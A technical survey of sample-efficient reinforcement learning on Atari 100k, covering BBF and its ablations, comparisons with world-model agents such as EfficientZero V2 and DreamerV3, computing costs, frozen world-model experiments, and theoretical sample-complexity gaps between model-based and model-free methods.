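BBF computes its value targets with a target network, a second copy of the main network whose weights are a moving average of the main network's recent weights. A sudden error in the main network therefore enters the targets only gradually. DrQ and SPR omitted this copy in the belief that it was unnecessary or even harmful with little data.

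BBF also keeps SPR's self-predictive loss. It drops Rainbow's noisy layers, which add random variation to the network to encourage exploration. Removing them had no significant effect on scores, and keeping them would have required 2.5 times as much computation for each pass through the network.

Schwarzer and colleagues list these results for BBF and earlier model-free agents on the 26 games:

| Agent | Runs per game | IQM | Optimality gap | Median | Mean |
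|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 100 | 0.183 | 0.698 | 0.189 | 0.350 |
| DrQ(ε) | 100 | 0.280 | 0.631 | 0.313 | 0.465 |
| SPR | 100 | 0.337 | 0.577 | 0.396 | 0.616 |
| SR-SPR | 30 | 0.631 | 0.433 | 0.685 | 1.272 |
| BBF | 50 | 1.045 | 0.344 | 0.917 | 2.247 |

DrQ(ε) is DrQ with adjusted settings. All five agents had the same two hours of play, so reusing that play more effectively raised the IQM almost sixfold. BBF beat the human reference in 12 games, compared with 2 for DER. The means are a less reliable measure of progress. One game, Up N Down, provides about 30% of SR-SPR's mean.

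BBF achieved this without more computation than its predecessor, SR-SPR. A BBF run takes about 10 hours on half of an A100 graphics processor, or roughly 5 processor hours. An SR-SPR run at a replay ratio of 16 takes about 24 hours on a quarter of an A100, or roughly 6 processor hours.

### Which parts of BBF matter

Schwarzer and colleagues removed one part at a time and trained each version 15 times per game, at replay ratios of 2 and 8. Resets were clearly important, and moving the convolutional weights by 50% worked better than SR-SPR's 20%. Performance also dropped substantially without the self-predictive loss, so the loss remains useful even with a larger network and many more updates.

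Changing the update horizon during training worked much better than fixing it at 3 or 10. This is good evidence that the agent benefits from both fast early learning and more accurate later targets, since neither fixed value provides both. Raising the discount factor during training also worked better than keeping it fixed.

Weight decay helped more at a replay ratio of 8 than at 2, as expected if it works by limiting overfitting. The target network had only a modest effect in SR-SPR, mostly at high replay ratios, but was critical in BBF at every ratio. A researcher who tested large networks without a target network could easily have concluded that they do not suit Atari 100k.

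These experiments show that BBF depends on each part when the others are present, but not how much each part would add to another agent. For example, a larger network lowered SR-SPR's score, whereas BBF scored lower when its network was narrower than four times the standard width.

BBF and SR-SPR both improved as their replay ratios rose, and BBF's IQM stayed about 0.45 above SR-SPR's. Schwarzer and colleagues did not expect such a constant difference and have no explanation for it. The constant difference suggests that more updates and BBF's other changes help independently of each other, at least over the range they tested.

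### Training for a million steps

An agent tuned for two hours of play might stop improving soon afterwards. To test this, Schwarzer and colleagues trained SPR, SR-SPR and BBF for a million steps, or about 18.5 hours of play, on 55 Atari games with sticky actions. They used a replay ratio of 2 and left the other settings unchanged.

SPR and SR-SPR stagnated, and by the end SR-SPR had lost most of its lead over SPR. Resets had helped SR-SPR learn faster from a small amount of data, but they didn't help it reach a higher level with more data. BBF kept improving and stayed ahead of both. In fewer than 200,000 steps, it passed the final level that DQN reached after 50 million. After a million steps, it had reached the level that Rainbow reached after 20 million.

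BBF's advantage therefore extends beyond the first two hours, although BBF and Rainbow were tuned for very different budgets. Standard Rainbow makes one update every four steps, or 5 million updates over 20 million steps. BBF made 2 million updates in its run, on a larger network.

### Five learners instead of one

Feigenbaum and colleagues designed MeanQ-BBF, an agent that trains five BBF networks together and averages their action values. It uses the average to choose actions and to compute the targets for all five networks.

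Averaging reduces overestimation because the networks are unlikely to overestimate the same action by the same amount. If their errors were independent, the typical error of the average would be 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's error, but they are only partly independent because the networks learn from shared targets and the same kind of play. To keep the networks as different as possible, Feigenbaum and colleagues gave each one its own replay buffer, priorities for choosing transitions and self-prediction module. They also removed BBF's target network and double Q-learning, reasoning that averaging already makes the targets more stable and less inflated.

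They compared MeanQ-BBF with plain BBF and with a single BBF network made five times wider, all at a replay ratio of 2:

| Agent | Weights (millions) | IQM | Processor hours relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, five times wider | 210 | 0.72 | 14.03 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 | 0.96 | 8.11 |

Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute the wide network's low score to overfitting. They did not retune the resets or the weight decay for it, so a very large single network might do better with different settings. In Boxing, the wide network averaged 8.9 points, while the other two agents each averaged 82.7.

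MeanQ-BBF's lead over plain BBF is less certain. Its average score is higher in 14 games, the same in Boxing and lower in 11 (the paper counts 15 wins). Five runs per game leave a lot of uncertainty about individual games. In Kangaroo, for instance, plain BBF averaged 5,344 and MeanQ-BBF 2,497, but both agents' scores varied by about 3,000 points from run to run. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of removing double Q-learning and the target network.

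Training five networks takes more than five times as much computation as training one because each network's targets use the estimates of all five. Each training step requires 25 target calculations, five per network, instead of one.

Making more updates may improve BBF with less computation than adding networks. Increasing its replay ratio from 2 to 8 requires four times as many updates, and Schwarzer and colleagues' score at 8 is about 0.2 higher than the 0.84 that Feigenbaum and colleagues measured at 2. Using five networks added 0.12 and took about eight times the computation. This comparison is rough because the scores come from different experiments, one with 50 runs per game and the other with five. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve at a replay ratio of 8 too, but lacked the computing resources to test this. With four times as many updates, it would probably take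 about 32 times as many processor hours as plain BBF took in their experiment.

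## How the agents compare on the same budget, and what the model contributes

After two hours of practice per game, the best agent that searches a learned model scores only slightly higher on average than the best agent that relies on stored experience. Wang and colleagues, who designed EfficientZero V2, compiled these human-normalised scores for the 26 Atari 100k games:

| Agent | What it does with learned predictions | Mean | Median |
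|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Generates training data | 0.443 | 0.144 |
| MuZero | Searches | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR | Training signal only (model-free) | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| DreamerV3 | Generates training data | 1.120 | 0.490 |
| EfficientZero | Searches | 1.945 | 1.090 |
| BBF | Training signal only (model-free) | 2.247 | 0.917 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Searches | 2.428 | 1.286 |

Agents with world models are at both the top and the bottom of the table, with means from 0.44 to 2.43. The range for model-free agents is almost as wide if it includes DrQ, which has a mean of 0.36 in the same compilation. The gap between the best agent of each type is 0.18, about a tenth of either range. Among the agents in the table, SimPLe had the highest mean in 2019, SPR in 2020, EfficientZero in 2021, BBF in 2023 and EfficientZero V2 in 2024. The lead has switched between the two types four times. Other details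 of an agent's design seem to matter much more than whether it has a world model.

The numbers are less exact than they look. Wang and colleagues took most of the scores from earlier papers, which used different numbers of runs. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, BBF's scores average 50 runs per game and EfficientZero's average three. DreamerV3 has no score for Up N Down, and its Boxing score of 52.7 is identical to EfficientZero's. That score looks like a copying error, since the latest version of the DreamerV3 paper gives 82, and a mean of 1.25 across games. V2's listed scores average 2.68, which would widen its lead over BBF to 0.43, still less than a quarter of either range.

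V2 scores higher than BBF in 16 games and lower in 10. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. V2 also has the higher mean, but without Asterix and Demon Attack, BBF's mean is slightly higher, 2.11 against 2.08.

Other summaries disagree about which agent is better. If the six best and six worst games of each agent are left out, V2 averages 1.30 and BBF 1.14. But V2 falls short of the human reference by 0.34 on average and BBF by 0.31, so BBF does slightly better when the weakest games count. (Both calculations use each agent's average score per game.)

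Wang and colleagues attribute V2's lead over BBF to V2's learned model and search. They may be right, but the two agents also differ in their networks, value targets and reset schedules, and no experiment changes only the model.

### Which games favour a world model

The kind of game does not explain which agent wins. In both Assault and Demon Attack, the player moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at attackers above, yet BBF does better in Assault and V2 does better in Demon Attack. In Freeway, BBF scores 25.5 and V2 scores 0. V2's search is not the obvious cause, because the original EfficientZero also searches and scored 21.8.

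The results are consistent in some games, though. BBF beats both versions of EfficientZero in ten games and loses to both in another ten. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the published scores of three more world-model agents: STORM, Simulus and TWISTER, which has a transformer world model. With both versions of EfficientZero, IRIS and DreamerV3, that makes seven world-model agents. BBF loses to all seven in Crazy Climber, Gopher and Kung Fu Master, and beats them all in Amidar, Assault, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, James Bond and Road Runner.

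Crazy Climber, Gopher and Kung Fu Master have no obvious feature in common. The player climbs a building in the first, guards vegetables in the second and fights a line of opponents in the third. The pattern also depends on a single strong model-free agent, BBF, so it may reflect that agent's strengths and weaknesses more than the value of a model.

### Newer comparisons and reruns

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 often leave out the strongest agents of one type or the other. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art and BBF as notable, but compares its own agent only with world-model agents that do not search. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares DreamerV3, which has a mean of 1.25, with four Q-learning agents that score well below it: an improved Rainbow (0.54), SPR (0.65), MR.Q (0.91) and NASDAQ itself (0.93). It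 leaves out BBF, whose mean of 2.25 would reverse the apparent advantage of using a world model.

Tests on unfamiliar games are useful because nobody has tuned BBF or DreamerV3 for them. *AXIOM* (2025) introduces an agent that plans with a learned model of the objects on the screen, and compares it with both on a set of simple new games. In Hunt, DreamerV3 was still close to random play after 100,000 steps, while BBF kept improving until it matched the score AXIOM had reached after 10,000. In Gold, both agents learned but levelled off below the score AXIOM had reached after 10,000 steps. AXIOM and DreamerV3, the fastest and slowest learners in Hunt, are both model-based. A model seems to help most when its form suits the task, as a model of separate objects does in these games.

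Feigenbaum and colleagues reran BBF, and Lu and colleagues have now rerun DreamerV3, training it once on each game. The scores in the DreamerV3 rerun average 0.81, compared with 1.25 in the latest DreamerV3 paper. Up N Down accounts for 0.13 of that difference, with a score of 9,051 in the rerun and 46,910 in the paper. One run per game is too few to show that the published mean is wrong, but the lower mean does show how much the result depends on a few unstable games. A rerun of V2 by another group would be valuable for the same reason.

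### Computing costs

Schwarzer and colleagues estimated how much hardware several agents need for one game. The table combines their estimates with the processor times from the latest DreamerV3 paper:

| Agent | Hardware and time per game | Graphics processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | One A100 for a tenth of a day | 2.4 |
| BBF | Half an A100 for 10 hours | 5 |
| EfficientZero | Four processors for 8.5 hours, plus about 512 CPU cores | 34 |
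| IRIS | Half an A100 for a week | 84 |
| SimPLe | One A100 for five days | 120 |

The agents that use the least and the most graphics processor time both train on imagined experience. BBF uses about twice as much time as DreamerV3 but scores much higher. It scores about the same as EfficientZero with roughly a seventh of the time, although the processors may not be equally fast.

The design of the world model affects the cost enormously. On a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 4.5 hours to train DreamerV3 on one game, 23 to 25 hours for Simulus, and 145 to 150 hours for the diffusion-based DIAMOND. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) presents a simpler world-model agent, SGF, that trains in 1.5 hours on an A100. This is a quarter of DreamerV3's time in that comparison, though both agents took 1.5 billion imagined steps. (The DreamerV3 in that comparison must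 have used heavier settings than the latest version, which takes about 192 million.)

Wang and colleagues do not report how long V2 takes to train on Atari. They note that it has a smaller network than BBF and a lower replay ratio, making one update per real step instead of eight. But each V2 update uses 256 stored sequences and each BBF update uses 32, so both agents replay 256 sequences per real step. V2 also searches again from stored states to produce its training targets, so its lower replay ratio doesn't by itself show that it needs less computation.

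The agents also differ in how much computation they need to choose a move. BBF passes the screen through its network once, whereas V2 runs 16 simulations in its model and EfficientZero runs 50.

### Smaller and larger budgets

After 50,000 steps, BBF had a higher IQM than three world-model agents, IRIS, TWM and the 2023 version of DreamerV3, had after 100,000. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF at a replay ratio of 2 with sticky actions, neither of which should make its task easier. Training it for 40,000 steps takes about an hour on half an A100.

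The effect of a larger budget depends on the agent. SimPLe lost its lead over PPO, a model-free agent, by 500,000 steps. Wang and colleagues found that V2's lead over its rivals shrank with more data. But *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a large advantage for DreamerV3 after 2.5 million steps, or about 46 hours of play. DreamerV3's mean was 3.74, compared with 1.08 for Rainbow and 2.54 for ULD, an agent that combines model-free learning with features learned by predicting dynamics. The comparison does not include BBF.

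MuZero's relative position changes the most with more play. After two hours, it scored below SPR, and its mean score was only half of DreamerV3's. Hafner and colleagues list scores for MuZero, DreamerV3 and PPO after 200 million frames. In the 18 games from Alien to Demon Attack in their alphabetical list, DreamerV3 scores higher than MuZero in nine, lower in eight and the same in Boxing. Both do much better than PPO, which scores below DreamerV3 in all 18 games and above MuZero only in Chopper Command.

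These results contradict the common expectation that model-based agents learn quickly but end up with lower scores. However, PPO is a weak baseline because it uses each batch of experience for only a few updates before discarding it. The scores do not show how an agent like BBF would compare after the same amount of play.

The ranking can also depend on which part of training the scores are averaged over. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares an agent called Wayfarer with DreamerV3 over 200 million frames on a set of difficult games. Its main results average the last 10% of training. When the average covers all of training, Wayfarer's relative mean improves, and Wayfarer does about as well as DreamerV3 or better on every summary measure. Agents that learn early score higher on this average, so it is closer to a measure of sample efficiency than the final score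 is.

### Whether BBF is really model-free

BBF learns to predict its next latent state from the current one and the action, although Schwarzer and colleagues call it model-free. They describe its self-predictive loss and EfficientZero's as "extremely similar". Wang and colleagues cite SPR, which BBF builds on, as the origin of the loss in EfficientZero V2. Both SPR and V2 predict up to five steps ahead and give the loss a weight of 2.

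BBF and EfficientZero both do much worse without this self-supervised loss. Schwarzer and colleagues note that their result for BBF seems to contradict Li and colleagues (2022), who found that such losses do not improve learning from images. The benefit may therefore depend on the rest of the agent.

BBF can be called model-free because it never uses these predictions to generate experience or compare actions. Its value targets contain only rewards it received and the estimated values of states it reached. BBF would choose the same moves if its predictor were deleted after training, whereas EfficientZero couldn't search without its dynamics network. The term "model-based" would also be too broad if it covered every agent that learns to predict, since an action value is itself a prediction.

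The argument against calling BBF model-free is that it learns a predictor similar to MuZero's dynamics network. Both take a latent state and an action and return the next latent state, but MuZero's network also predicts the reward. If researchers added a reward predictor, BBF could in principle use the two predictors to search. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe model-free learning as doing without "explicit dynamics modeling", yet they list BBF's prediction of future latent states among its components. On this view, "model-free" describes how the designers use BBF's predictor more than what the agent has learned about the game.

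DreamerV3 makes the boundary even less clear. Like BBF, it plays without look-ahead, and it differs from BBF mainly in learning from imagined rollouts.

Defining the term by how an agent uses its model is still more helpful for comparing methods, because it separates the effect of learning to predict from the effect of imagined practice or search. BBF is evidence that an agent can learn quickly without imagined practice or search, but because it trains with a self-predictive loss, it doesn't show that an agent can do so without learning to predict. DrQ(ε), which has no such loss, scores far below BBF, though the two agents also differ in many other ways.

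### Training a new policy in a finished world model

Lu and colleagues tested whether agents that learn well with a world model have an accurate one, using DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM in Pong. They trained each agent in the usual way, froze its world model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside that model, using the agent's own learning method. They then tested the original and new policies in 20 real games. Scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

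| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

All of the new policies lost badly, including those from models that had helped train nearly perfect players. To find out why, Lu and colleagues let a separate policy, trained in real Pong, play inside each frozen model. Sometimes the ball or a paddle disappeared, the ball bounced incorrectly or changed direction for no reason, or the paddle did not respond to the chosen action. But each agent's original policy produced visually consistent play in its own model, probably because the model had learned from the situations that policy usually reached.

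Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 26 games for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have taken about 17 days per game. The means in this table are human-normalised averages of the scores they list:

| Agent | Games in which the new policy scored lower / the same / higher | Mean, original | Mean, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 23 / 2 / 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| TWISTER | 22 / 1 / 3 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
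| Simulus | 22 / 1 / 3 | 1.73 | 1.29 |
| STORM | 26 / 0 / 0 | 1.03 | −0.14 |

The new policies were worse in 93 of the 104 comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. Simulus kept three quarters of its mean score, although its median fell from 0.75 to 0.26. A new policy trained with its frozen model scored 138 in Breakout and 30.8 in Freeway, close to the original agent's 162 and 31.6, so a finished world model can be useful by itself in some games.

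At the other extreme, STORM's new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play scores 10,781. A policy that does worse than random play is probably repeating a useless action. STORM's model also responded poorly to actions in Pong, so a policy trained inside it may have received little signal about which actions were better.

### Whether the model works as local data augmentation

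Lu and colleagues suggest that the model in these agents may only need to produce useful variations on what the current policy is experiencing, while new real data keeps correcting the model. It would not need to simulate the whole game. They compare this to data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training data, such as the shifted images DrQ uses. If they are right, training with a model would be closer to model-free learning than it appears.

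This would explain why a new policy can learn poorly from a finished model. The new policy starts with different behaviour and soon reaches situations that the model predicts badly. It can also learn to exploit the model's errors, because it never collects the real experience that would correct them.

If constant correction is what makes the model useful, freezing it during training should hurt the agent, and freezing it earlier should hurt more. Lu and colleagues tested this in Pong by running each agent for one and a half times its normal training period. They stopped updating the world model at different points but let the agent keep playing real games and training its policy inside the model. These were the final scores:

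| Agent | Frozen halfway through the normal period | Frozen at three quarters | Frozen at the end of the normal period | Model never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

Freezing the model hurt DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER, which supports part of the hypothesis. DreamerV3 lost every point even when its model was frozen after the normal training period. Its policy had played better earlier, so further training in the frozen model probably made it worse.

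The timing of the freeze mostly did not have the predicted effect. DIAMOND did worse the later its model was frozen, the opposite of the prediction, and Simulus did better with a frozen model than without one. STORM's final scores follow the predicted order exactly, although Lu and colleagues describe its results as non-monotonic. Continual correction seems to matter for some agents, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

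Another likely cause is that world models learn poorly about small objects. Lu and colleagues trained new world models on a fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps, with an extra penalty for errors in the part of the image around the ball. They then trained policies on the images these models generated. With the penalty, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3, from −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21. Each average covers three trained models. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the same test scores, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

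The training data also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained the ordinary Simulus model on Pong steps collected by STORM instead of DIAMOND, the policies it produced averaged 1.0 instead of −16.8. A world model that performs poorly may therefore do much better when trained on a different agent's play.

Another limitation is that each comparison between an original and a new policy uses a single training run. The uncertainties that Lu and colleagues report describe how scores varied over 20 test games, not how they might vary between training runs, which can be a large difference. In Freeway, their TWISTER and STORM agents scored 0 and 0.2, while the published scores are 32 and 34, so new policies trained from those runs could hardly score lower. New policies did worse in nearly nine in ten comparisons, which is enough to establish that they usually do worse, but one run per game is not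 enough to measure the loss in any particular game.

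## What theory proves about the difference

Theorists study a method's sample complexity, which is the number of transitions it needs to guarantee a nearly optimal policy on any problem, not just on the games in a benchmark. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the policy's expected return from every state is within a chosen error ε of the best possible.

Most of the theory concerns problems with a finite number of states (S) and actions (A) and with rewards between 0 and 1. The bounds also depend on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and returns lie between 0 and 100, so an ε of 1 is 1% of the range.

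### Finite problems with a simulator

The simplest results leave out exploration by assuming a simulator that the learner can query about any state and action. Each query returns one randomly drawn next state. A model-based learner queries every state-action pair equally often, records how often each next state occurs, and computes the best policy for those frequencies. A model-free learner updates its action values from the samples without estimating transition probabilities.

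Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that the model-based learner needs about

S × A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. They credit Azar and colleagues with proving, in 2012, that no method can do better in the worst case when ε is at most 1. A method that reaches this limit is called minimax optimal.

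A rough calculation explains the cube. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole return lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most about 10,000. Spread over 100 steps, this is a variance of 100 per step, so the value of the next state typically varies by about 10. An average over N samples is then wrong by about 10/√N at each step, and over 100 steps the errors add up to 1,000/√N. Keeping the total below 1 takes a million samples per pair, which is 100 cubed. If the value of the next state could vary by 100 at every step, the total would be 10,000/√N, and 100 million samples per pair would be needed.

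Plain Q-learning does worse. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that its sample complexity grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon. These are the rates for a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 1, with constants and logarithms left out:

| Method | Growth with the horizon | Samples per state-action pair | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
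| Fitted model and planning | 1/(1 − γ)³ | 1 million | Policy |
| Plain Q-learning | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ | 100 million | Action values |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | 1/(1 − γ)³ | 1 million | Action values |

In the worst case, where outcomes are random, a problem with ten states and two actions takes 20 million samples with a model and 2 billion with plain Q-learning. In the ten-state corridor, where each move always has the same result, 20 queries would give an exact model.

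The extra factor arises because Q-learning overestimates values when it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Li, Cai and colleagues proved that the same update reaches the best possible rate when there is only one action, and so no maximum to take. They also constructed a four-state problem with two actions on which Q-learning needs the fourth power, for two standard choices of learning rate.

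The factor of 100 compares growth rates, however, and is not a measured ratio at a discount factor of 0.99. The lower bound for Q-learning also contains a squared logarithm. If the bound's unknown constant is 1, Q-learning needs at least about 600,000 samples per pair, which is less than the million in the table. The theorem proves that plain Q-learning falls behind as the horizon grows, but it does not establish how far behind it is at 100 steps.

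If Q-learning instead replayed stored samples until its values stopped changing, it would find the best policy for the recorded frequencies. The theorem by Agarwal, Kakade and Yang covers any method that finds a nearly optimal policy for those frequencies, so it would also cover this version of Q-learning.

### Removing the extra factor without a model

Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, removed the extra factor without storing the samples or fitting a model. The method works in rounds. At the start of each round, it fixes a copy of the current action values, Q̄, and uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average Q-learning target that Q̄ would give for each state and action. It then updates Q with new samples, using the target

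target from Q − target from Q̄ + average target from Q̄

The first two terms use the same sample, so most of the sampling noise cancels out. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 100 or a state worth 0, with no immediate reward and no discounting. The ordinary target is then either 100 or 0. If the two states have values of 98 and 0 under Q̄, the difference between the first two terms is 2 or 0, and the average target from Q̄ is 49. The new target is therefore 51 or 49, which has the same mean as the ordinary target but one fiftieth of the spread.

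Each round halves the guaranteed error and averages over a batch four times as large as the previous round's. The method stores a few tables of action values but no transition probabilities. *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) later introduced another model-free algorithm that reaches the same limit.

Accurate action values do not guarantee an equally good policy. If the values are off by 1, the agent may choose a slightly worse action at every step, and over an effective horizon of 100 steps the losses can add up to about 100. According to Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, the first method to reach the optimal rate for policies was also model-free, a form of value iteration that Sidford and colleagues published in 2018. The model-based method was no worse, but its proof came later because earlier analyses were too loose.

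The later proof also shows that a learned model can be useful while it is still far from accurate. In a problem with ten million states, a million samples per state-action pair cover at most a tenth of the possible next states. The policy can still be nearly optimal, because planning requires only the average value of the states that follow an action, which can be estimated without knowing every state's probability.

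Agarwal, Kakade and Yang proved this for ε up to 10 when the discount factor is 0.99. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to the whole range of ε, up to 100, for slightly modified planners. One of these planners adds small random amounts to the rewards so that no two policies tie. The guarantee now starts at about 100 samples per pair instead of 10,000, though it allows very large errors with so few samples.

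### Learning without a simulator

A real agent can sample a state only by reaching it, so it must also explore. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) studied finite problems in which each episode lasts H steps. They measured regret, which is the total return the agent loses over all episodes compared with the best policy.

One version of Q-learning starts with optimistic values and adds a bonus to each target. The bonus shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a state, which encourages the agent to try actions it has rarely taken. After T steps, the regret is at most about √(H³SAT), compared with √(H²SAT) for the best model-based methods, which match the lower limit for any method. With 100-step episodes (H = 100), the model-free bound is ten times as high. Because both bounds grow with the square root of T, the model-free agent would need 100 times as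 many episodes to guarantee the same average loss per episode. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it does not prove that every model-free method must need 100 times as many episodes.

The bound also has a second term, √(H⁹S³A³), which matters until T is very large. For ten states, two actions and 100-step episodes, this term is about 90 billion. An agent cannot lose more than 1 per step, so the bound guarantees nothing until it has taken more than 90 billion steps. Jin and colleagues do not know whether the term is necessary or only a product of their proof.

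The way an agent explores can matter far more than whether it has a model. If Q-learning starts with values of 0 and explores by occasional random moves, its regret on some problems grows in proportion to T until it reaches about A^(H/2). With two actions and 100-step episodes, this is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A learning rate that averages all past targets equally, as Chang and Bansal's slow forward learner did, can also require a number of samples that is exponential in H. Jin and colleagues therefore give recent targets more weight. On the hundredth visit with 100-step episodes, their learning rate is about 0.5, whereas equal averaging would use 0.01.

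In this setting, "model-free" means in practice that the agent stores only its action values and some counts, not the larger table of transition estimates. The distinction is less clear when a model records only outcomes that occurred, because with many states and few samples such a model may need little more memory than the action values.

### An exponential gap in factored problems

A table treats all states as unrelated, but many real problems have structure that a model can use. In a factored problem, the state consists of several variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Suppose there are 20 variables with four possible values each, and the next value of each variable depends on the current value of just one. For each action and time step, the model needs 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 probabilities, while a table of action values needs an entry for each of the 4²⁰ states, or about a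 trillion.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model-free learner can need exponentially more experience than a model-based one. They constructed a family of factored problems in which the number of episodes a model-based learner needs grows only polynomially with the episode length H, while a model-free learner needs about 2ᴴ episodes, or about a million when H is 20. With far fewer episodes, the model-free learner has at least a one-in-three chance, on some problem in the family, of ending up more than 0.5 below the best return, where the total reward never exceeds 1.

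A combination lock roughly illustrates why a learned model can reduce the experience an agent needs. Suppose the lock has 20 switches, each of which must be up or down, and a light beside each switch shows whether it is correct. A learner that models each light can find the combination after one attempt, but one that finds out only whether the lock opens may have to try all 2²⁰ combinations.

The theorem depends on a similar loss of information. Sun and colleagues define an algorithm as model-free if it gets information about a state only through the outputs of a given set of functions, such as possible action-value functions or policies. In the theorem, this set contains the optimal action-value function and policy for each candidate model. The learner cannot distinguish two states if every function in the set gives the same outputs for both.

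This definition is narrow. With a table, the set can include every possible action-value function, and the learner can work out the exact state from their outputs, so the definition no longer restricts the learner. Sun and colleagues also show that a richer set of functions can avoid the lower bound in their own example. The comparison also favors the model-based learner by assuming that its set of candidate models includes the true one, which is a stronger assumption than requiring the model-free learner's set to include the true action values.

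Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) argue in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the definition does not fit deep reinforcement learning, because the networks are usually large enough to represent many functions outside such a set. They add that model-free learning fails largely because rewards in the example are rare. BBF fits the definition especially poorly, since it takes the screen as input and also trains its latent states to predict later ones.

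### A gap that grows with dimension

The state of a machine is often a list of continuous measurements, such as positions and speeds. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a standard problem of this kind:

next state = A × state + B × control + noise

Here A and B are unknown matrices, the state consists of n numbers, the control consists of d numbers, and the cost is quadratic in both. A model-based method estimates the matrices by least squares and calculates a controller from the estimates.

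Tu and Recht first compared methods for estimating the value of a fixed controller. In a family of simple cases with an n-dimensional state, and with enough data, the squared error of the model-based estimate is proportional to n². The error of least-squares temporal difference learning, a classical model-free method, is proportional to at least n³, so it needs at least about n times as much data to be equally accurate. Dong and colleagues explain that each transition provides a whole vector for training the model, but only one number for training a value function.

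The second comparison was between methods for finding a good controller. The model-free method was policy gradient, which adds random noise to the controls and adjusts the policy towards the noise that worked well. Its accuracy depends heavily on the baseline, the amount it subtracts from each result to judge whether an action did better than expected. The last column applies the rates to a machine with 12 state numbers, six controls and episodes of T = 100 steps, ignoring constants:

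| Method | Excess cost after N episodes | Data needed relative to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantages | d²n/N | 6 |
| Policy gradient, exact value baseline | Tdn²/N | 1,200 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | T²dn³/N | 1.4 million |

Much of the gap depends on the details of the model-free method, as the range from 6 to 1.4 million shows. Even the best two versions are given exact baselines that a real agent would have to learn.

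Tu and Recht proved the disadvantage only for the particular model-free algorithms they analysed, not for every model-free method. The results also hold only as the amount of data becomes very large. For finding a controller, they cover an especially simple case in which control is not penalised and can cancel out the current state completely. Memory use would not distinguish the methods here, because the matrices and the action-value function are similar in size.

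### When the model is simpler than the values

Dong and colleagues constructed a problem with very simple dynamics but extremely complicated action values. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step moves its digits one place to the left and drops the first. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the first digit is 1. It can also give up a small amount of reward to add 1 to the digit in place H after the shift, where H is the effective horizon.

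If the effective horizon H is 4 and the state is 0.01100, shifting the digits gives 0.1100, and the agent can accept a penalty to change this to 0.1101. The new 1 reaches the first place and earns a reward four steps after that decision. The best policy accepts the penalty whenever digit H + 1 is 0. Plotted against the state, this policy switches back and forth 2ᴴ⁺¹ times, whereas the dynamics have at most three straight pieces for each action. A network with a fixed number of layers needs a number of units that grows exponentially with H to come close to the best return.

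Learning a model does not solve this problem if the agent uses the model only in training and still chooses its actions with a policy network. Dong and colleagues tested this on a semi-random problem of a similar type, whose best policy has 765 pieces. DQN failed to find a nearly optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. SLBO and MBPO, which train their policies on model-generated data, also failed. But when the researchers added three steps of look-ahead in a learned model to DQN's values, the agent was nearly optimal. In the constructed problem, each step of look-ahead halves the number of pieces that the value function needs, but it doubles the work if the agent checks every sequence of actions.

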